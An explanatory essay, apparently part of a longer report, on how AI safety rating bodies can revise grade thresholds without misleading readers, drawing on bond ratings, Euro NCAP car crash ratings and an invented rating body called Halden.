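| Developer | Score in both years | Old grade | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | A | A |
| 2 | 86 | A | A |
| 3 | 82 | B | B |
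| 4 | 78 | B | B |
| 5 | 76 | B | C |
| 6 | 75 | B | C |
| 7 | 73 | B | C |
| 8 | 71 | B | C |
| 9 | 66 | C | C |
| 10 | 58 | D | D |

The number of developers with a B or better falls from eight to four, although the average score is 75.6 in both years. A headline could truthfully report that half as many AI companies now earn a B or better, and most readers would conclude that the industry had become more dangerous.

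A reader who compares the average scores in each grade, instead of counting the developers, would come to the opposite conclusion. The average for a B rises from 75.8 under the old threshold to 80 under the new one, and the average for a C rises from 66 to 72.2. Both rise because Developers 5 to 8 were the weakest of the Bs and are now the strongest of the Cs. The effect went the other way in the bond market when Moody's moved weaker municipal borrowers up. The average borrower in a grade such as Aa2 became weaker, although no borrower's finances had changed.

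A revision can also hide progress. Suppose all ten developers improve by 3 points in the year the threshold rises. Six now have a B or better, down from eight the year before. Under the old threshold, eight would still have a B or better, so even a reader who had the counts under both thresholds would need the scores to see the improvement.

### Contracts and laws that name a grade

No law or public contract appears to require a particular AI safety grade yet. SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's code of practice and the White House accord do not set a minimum grade. A private contract could require one without outsiders knowing. Finance shows how the practice might spread, because banks, insurers and pension funds already face lower capital requirements and other costs when they hold better-rated bonds.

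A rule that depends on a grade gives the rating body power over people who never agreed to its method. Suppose a government department buys AI systems only from developers rated B or better. In the example above, the revision would immediately cut the number of eligible suppliers from eight to four, and the department might pay more because it received fewer bids. Customers whose contracts let them cancel when a supplier drops below a B could leave Developers 5 to 8, even though the systems they bought were as safe as before.

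Insurance has a similar problem. If an insurer charges $10 million a year and gives a 20% discount for a B, each of the four developers would lose the discount and pay $2 million more, even though its risk hadn't changed. Lowering the threshold would be worse for the insurer, because it would give the discount to riskier developers than those whose claims the insurer had used to set the price.

A contract can keep its safety requirement from changing when grade boundaries are revised by naming the score and the edition, for example "at least 70 points under the 2026 method". The parties then know what they agreed to, but if AI systems become much more capable during the contract's term, the 2026 method may no longer be strict enough. A contract that refers to the current grade adapts to new dangers, but it lets a third party change the terms. The fixed version seems better for a short contract,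 since it has less time to become obsolete. A longer contract could use the fixed version and require both sides to review it whenever the rating body revises its thresholds.

Lawmakers have another reason not to tie a law to the current threshold for a grade. Rating bodies for AI are mostly small private organisations, and if a law followed their latest threshold, they could change the law without a vote. The companies they grade would also have much more reason to press them for a lenient threshold.

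### Investment in a grade that may not last

Developer 8 has a score of 71. Suppose it had 66 until last year and spent $9 million on outside testing to earn its B, which brings in $4 million a year in extra profit. If the B lasts three years, the developer earns $12 million and recovers its investment. If the rating body raises the threshold after two years and the developer loses its B, the developer earns $8 million, which is $1 million less than it spent. A developer that expects frequent revisions may therefore decide not to invest, as the appliance industry warned.

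The money spent on testing may still have benefited the public by making the developer's systems safer. A rating body also has no duty to preserve a developer's grade forever. But if it wants grades to encourage expensive precautions, it has to keep the thresholds in place long enough for a developer to benefit. The ten years that the EU aims for would be far too long in AI, where a leading model can become outdated within months. Two or three years might be a reasonable compromise for thresholds on matters such as governance, with earlier changes for safeguards that researchers have shown to be ineffective.

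A threshold that never moves also weakens incentives. Once most developers have an A, those developers can't improve their grade by doing more, and customers can't use it to choose between them. A threshold that is too high similarly weakens incentives for developers far below it. Developer 9 needed 4 more points for a B before the revision. It now needs 11 and may give up, while Developer 5, which needs only one more point, has a strong incentive to try.

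Leaving the top grade empty, as the EU did, therefore works only if the next grade is within reach. In the AI Safety Index, all six grades above a C+ are empty, but if the Institute rounds down, Anthropic is 0.04 points short of a B−. Mistral would have to more than double its score to get even a D−. An empty grade just above the leading developers can encourage them to improve, but it gives little incentive to a company far behind, for which rising from an F to a D− is a more realistic goal.

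Raising a threshold can also lead developers to improve their scores without improving safety. *ESG Ratings Management* examined how companies responded when a rater gave certain criteria more weight. The companies reported better performance on those criteria, but *ESG Ratings Management* found no evidence that their behaviour had changed and describes the improvements as cosmetic. A developer that needs one more point for a B will probably look for the easiest one to gain, which may come from a new policy document rather than a better safeguard. A rating body that raises a threshold should therefore check more closely how the developers just below it gain their next few points.

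## Dated ratings, version labels and planned revisions

A rating body can raise its standard without misleading readers of older grades if it labels every grade with the date and version of the standard used. Car safety ratings have worked roughly this way for years. Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, has tested cars since 1997 and gives each model between zero and five stars. It keeps making the stars harder to earn and has detailed rules on how carmakers can use, renew and lose a rating.

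### Test years, scheduled revisions and expiry

Euro NCAP's *Visual Guidelines* (2024) allow carmakers to advertise a rating only with an approved star logo, which changes every year and includes a stamp such as "Car Test 2026". The year matters because the same number of stars can mean different levels of safety from one year to another. Euro NCAP's *How to read the stars* says that comparing ratings from different years is meaningful only if the rules changed little in between.

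A date rule also needs enforcement. The New Daily's *Carmakers accused of misleading consumers over crash test results* (2018) reported that many brands were ignoring a similar rule in Australia. The tests there had become steadily tougher, so without the date a buyer could easily mistake an old five-star rating for a new one.

Euro NCAP now revises its tests every three years and announces the changes well in advance. Euro NCAP (2022) published a roadmap in November 2022, and *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* lists revisions planned for 2026, 2029 and 2032. According to Euro NCAP's *Rating Review 2023* (2023), the board approved the new scoring scheme in December 2023, two years before it took effect. Carmakers had three years' notice of the 2026 revision, which Euro NCAP (2025) calls the largest since it introduced an overall star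 rating in 2009.

The scheme also raises some thresholds in steps. A car needs a minimum score in each of four parts of the assessment. For the part called Safe Driving, which covers features such as driver monitoring, the plan sets these minimums out of 100:

| Stars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Four | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Three | 40 | 50 | 60 |

A car with 62 points for Safe Driving and top marks elsewhere would get five stars in 2026, four in 2027 and three in 2028, even if the tests were identical and it borrowed the maximum 5 points from a neighbouring part. If a rated car already meets the next year's requirements and the tests have not changed, Euro NCAP automatically updates the year on its rating. A car with 85 points therefore does not look out of date just because it was tested in 2026.

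Ratings also expire. Under Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating stays valid for the rest of its three-year period and for two more periods. All ratings from 2026 to 2028 should therefore expire at the end of 2034, so a car rated in January 2026 would keep its rating for nine years and one rated in December 2028 would keep it for six. The programme's page for consumers still gives the limit as six years. That limit comes from an earlier protocol, Euro NCAP's *Application of Star Ratings*, which said the scheme would change so much in six years that citing an older result "would mislead consumers". The longer limit is hard to reconcile with that reason.

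When a Euro NCAP rating expires, newly built cars of that model become "unrated", but cars built while it was valid keep their stars. The expired rating can also remain in media reports, which Euro NCAP does not control. The Car Expert's *How to understand Euro NCAP car safety ratings* notes that the Range Rover's five stars from 2012 expired in January 2019, and that motoring media rarely update their reports after a rating expires.

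### Cars retested under later rules

In 2017 the Fiat Punto became the first car to get zero stars. Fiat had sold it since 2005, and The Courier's *Fiat Punto becomes first car to score zero star safety rating* reported that Fiat had made no major revisions to it since its original test. There was no single overall rating in 2005. Carbuyer's *Zero-star safety rating for Fiat Punto* reported that the car had received five stars for protecting adults and three each for protecting children and pedestrians. Some reports described the 2017 result as a fall from five stars to none, even though the five stars were only for protecting adults.

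In the 2017 test, the Punto still did well enough in those three areas for at least two stars. But the newer rules also required a minimum score for driver assistance and crash avoidance. The car scored nothing there because its only standard feature of that kind was a seatbelt reminder for the driver (Euro NCAP, 2017). Almost all of the fall in its rating therefore came from the change in the standard. The zero-star rating helped people compare new cars in 2017, but it did not mean that a Punto bought in 2005 had become more dangerous.

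The Renault Zoe's fall from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021 is harder to interpret, because both the standard and the car had changed. Which?'s *Popular small electric car gets zero stars* calls the 2013 programme much less challenging. Euro NCAP's *Renault Laguna’s Legacy Ruined as ZOE and Spring Debase Electric Car Safety* (2021) reports that Renault had replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. The two ratings do not show how much each change contributed. A laboratory could find out by testing a Zoe from 2013 under the 2021 rules.

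### Why AI ratings go out of date faster

Nobody can retest an AI developer as it was two years ago, and its systems may have changed as much as the company. A car built in 2026 will have much the same structure in 2030, but a company that runs its model online can change the safety filter for every user overnight, so that no customer still has the version the grade was based on. Models with open weights are a partial exception, because a downloaded copy stays the same until its user modifies it.

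Cars now depend on software too, and Euro NCAP has adapted its rules. Under its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), Euro NCAP publishes the software version of the car it tested, and the carmaker must confirm every 12 months that hardware and software are unchanged or that any changes meet set criteria. If the carmaker doesn't, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating. A yearly check would miss many changes in AI, where Brundage and colleagues expect updates to be far more frequent than in other regulated industries.

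An AI grade therefore needs at least the version of the test, the version of the system and the date of the evidence. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* cover part of this by requiring anyone who states a system's overall grade to give the language, the full name and version of the benchmark, the system tested and the date they retrieved the result. They may compare official results only if the benchmark, version and language are the same. MLCommons also bans publishing results from its practice tests, so a developer cannot advertise a good practice run as a grade.

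The retrieval date shows when someone looked up the grade, not when MLCommons tested the system, so a citation from October 2026 can refer to a much older test. The rules also do not require the citation to identify the reference system behind the grade. If MLCommons updated the reference system but kept the version number, two results could meet the rule for comparison even though their thresholds differed. Adding the test date and the version of the reference system to the citation would solve both problems.

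### When a finding needs a new review

Brundage and colleagues do not propose one expiry date for a whole audit. They match the frequency of review to how fast each part of a company changes:

| What the finding covers | When to review it |
|---|---|
| Governance, safety culture, security and incident response | In depth, for example once or twice a year |
| Training runs, releases, further training of a finished model and incidents | When they happen |
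| The model's behaviour online, its settings and how people use it | Continuously, with automated alerts |

Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers get access. It would also define which changes are large enough to require a new review. When such a change happens, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until the review is complete. Companies should warn auditors of planned changes, but auditors should not overreact to small ones.

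Deciding what counts as a small change is hard, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this for AI. Euro NCAP lets a modified car keep the tested car's rating if its test scores stay within 10% of that car's and its overall rating is no worse. A rule for AI should limit the change in failures rather than copy this limit on scores. If a chatbot refuses 98% of harmful requests, a 10% drop takes it to about 88%, so the share of harmful requests it answers rises from 2% to almost 12%.

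But it should copy Euro NCAP's practice of comparing a modified product with the one originally tested, not with the previous update. If each of five updates lowers the score by 9%, each stays within a 10% limit when compared with the previous version, but the final score is 38% below the original. The second update would already exceed the limit if it were compared with the original.

### A revision from start to finish

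An invented rating body, Halden, shows how a planned revision could work. Halden uses 40 indicators to score four developers out of 100. A B starts at 70 points, a C at 60, and anything lower is a D. Version 1 of the rating mostly covers chatbots, but developers now earn much of their income from agents.

1. **Reason.** In March 2027 Halden announces that version 2 will replace eight indicators on chatbots with eight on agents. It publishes a draft, explains what version 1 misses, and asks for comments.
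2. **Evidence.** It stops collecting evidence on 30 June, including evidence for the new indicators, and saves a copy of everything.
3. **Scoring.** The same reviewers score this evidence under both versions. They score the 32 shared indicators once and use those scores in both totals.
4. **Publication.** In October Halden publishes both totals for every developer. Version 1 still provides the official grade for 2027.
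5. **Starting date.** Halden announces that version 2 will provide the official grade from the 2028 edition, which will use evidence up to 30 June 2028.
6. **Old series.** It promises to publish version 1 scores alongside the new ones until the 2029 edition.
7. **Corrections.** It opens a public log that lists every later change to a score, with the date, the reason and the original figure.

By the end of 2028, readers have four scores for each developer:

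| Developer | 2027 evidence, version 1 | 2027 evidence, version 2 | 2028 evidence, version 1 | 2028 evidence, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow | **76 (B)** | 66 (C) | 79 (B) | **72 (B)** |
| Nesbit | **74 (B)** | 65 (C) | 74 (B) | **65 (C)** |
| Orford | **73 (B)** | 71 (B) | 66 (C) | **64 (C)** |
| Penrose | **72 (B)** | 63 (C) | 67 (C) | **57 (D)** |

The official grades are in bold. Nesbit and Orford both lost 9 points and dropped from a B to a C, but the other columns show different causes. Nesbit's 2027 evidence earns 9 points less under version 2, and its score then stays at 65, so the new standard accounts for the whole drop. Orford lost only 2 points to the new standard and the other 7 because its conduct got worse.

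Marlow had to improve to keep its B, because its 2027 conduct would have received a C under version 2. Penrose fell from a B to a D because it lost 9 points to the new standard and 6 to worse conduct.

Halden can sum up each developer's result in one line, such as "Nesbit: C (65) under version 2, evidence to 30 June 2028. Version 1: B (74), unchanged since 2027."

In February 2029 Halden discovers that it wrongly credited Penrose with outside tests before a 2027 release, when the tests took place afterwards. Both of Penrose's 2027 scores drop by 3 points, to 69 and 60, and its official grade for that year becomes a C. The correction also halves Penrose's later decline under version 2, from 6 points to 3.

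When a test result is invalid, Euro NCAP retests the car and publishes only the new result. When it reassesses an improved car, it publishes the new rating alongside the original. Halden should keep even an invalid grade visible, marked as corrected, because customers may have relied on it for over a year.

### What an orderly revision costs

Halden's reviewers score 48 indicators instead of 40, which is 20% more work. The increase is this small only because they score each indicator separately and most indicators stay the same. If reviewers gave each developer one letter per domain, as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers do, they would have to grade every affected domain twice. Developers also have to spend time collecting evidence for indicators that are about to be dropped. For a small organisation, publishing both versions in two editions is probably enough, because most of the benefit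 comes from the first edition.

Confidential evidence is a bigger obstacle to rescoring. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine sensitive material at the company's offices or on monitored devices, so the auditors may have no copy to rescore later. Carmakers have the same concern about confidentiality, and Euro NCAP treats their data as belonging to them and uses it only as far as the assessment requires.

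A rating body can solve part of this problem by finishing the draft of its new version before the audit begins, so that auditors can apply both versions while they still have access. The company could also keep a sealed copy of the evidence, while the rating body keeps a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint could not restore a file that the company had deleted. If rescoring is impossible, the rating body should say so instead of estimating the missing score.

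Euro NCAP wants carmakers to use advance notice to prepare, because a carmaker that adds better brakes to keep its fifth star has made the car safer. Halden likewise gains if Nesbit spends the nine months before the 2028 deadline building better oversight for its agents. But a developer that knows the exact test prompts in advance can train its model to pass them without making it safer in other situations.

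Halden should therefore announce what it will measure and how much each item counts, but keep the prompts private. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest planting distinctive data in the tests so that auditors can detect whether a model has trained on them. These precautions don't help when a company can satisfy an indicator with a new policy document. In those cases, reviewers need evidence that staff follow the policy.

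The length of notice is also a compromise. Three years' notice is reasonable for cars, which take years to design, but several generations of AI models could appear in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards take years to update while AI capabilities change within months, and they recommend durable goals with methods that can change faster. Halden could give a year's notice of new goals or thresholds and replace worn-out test prompts at every edition, provided it checks that the new prompts are as difficult as the old ones.

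### Emergency changes

Some dangers need a response before the next edition, but many of them don't require a new standard. If Orford switches off a safeguard in May, Halden can review Orford immediately under the current version and publish a new, dated grade. Halden needs to make an emergency change to the standard only when the current version doesn't account for the danger. For example, researchers might find a simple trick that defeats a filter that earned three of the four developers full marks.

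Euro NCAP similarly reserved the right to add further restrictions to its 2026 scheme if necessary, because it could not foresee every drawback. This power is useful, but a rating body could abuse it to skip consultation or punish one company.

Halden's staff should be able to propose an emergency change but not approve it. A standing panel of three outsiders could decide, for example a technical expert, an experienced auditor and a representative of the people who use the ratings. None of them should work for a rated developer, take money from one or own shares in one. At least two would have to approve the change in writing. Developers should get a few days to correct factual errors, but no veto. If governments create the body that Brundage and colleagues propose for overseeing auditors, it could review the panel's decisions afterwards.

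The panel should only be able to make the standard stricter. Relaxing a requirement that is too strict can usually wait for the normal process, and a fast way to do it would attract lobbying. Each emergency change should lapse after 90 days unless the panel renews it, which it could do only once. After that, the change should continue only if Halden adopts it through an ordinary revision with double scoring. The panel could also withdraw a change early if it turned out to be a mistake.

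Halden should print the emergency result next to the normal grade: "Marlow: B under version 2. D under emergency rule 1, in force 12 May to 10 August 2029, because its filter fails against a newly discovered attack." Customers get the warning at once and can still see from the B that Marlow's conduct has not changed. If Marlow repairs the filter in June and passes a new test, Halden can remove the D and record the date without interrupting the version 2 series.
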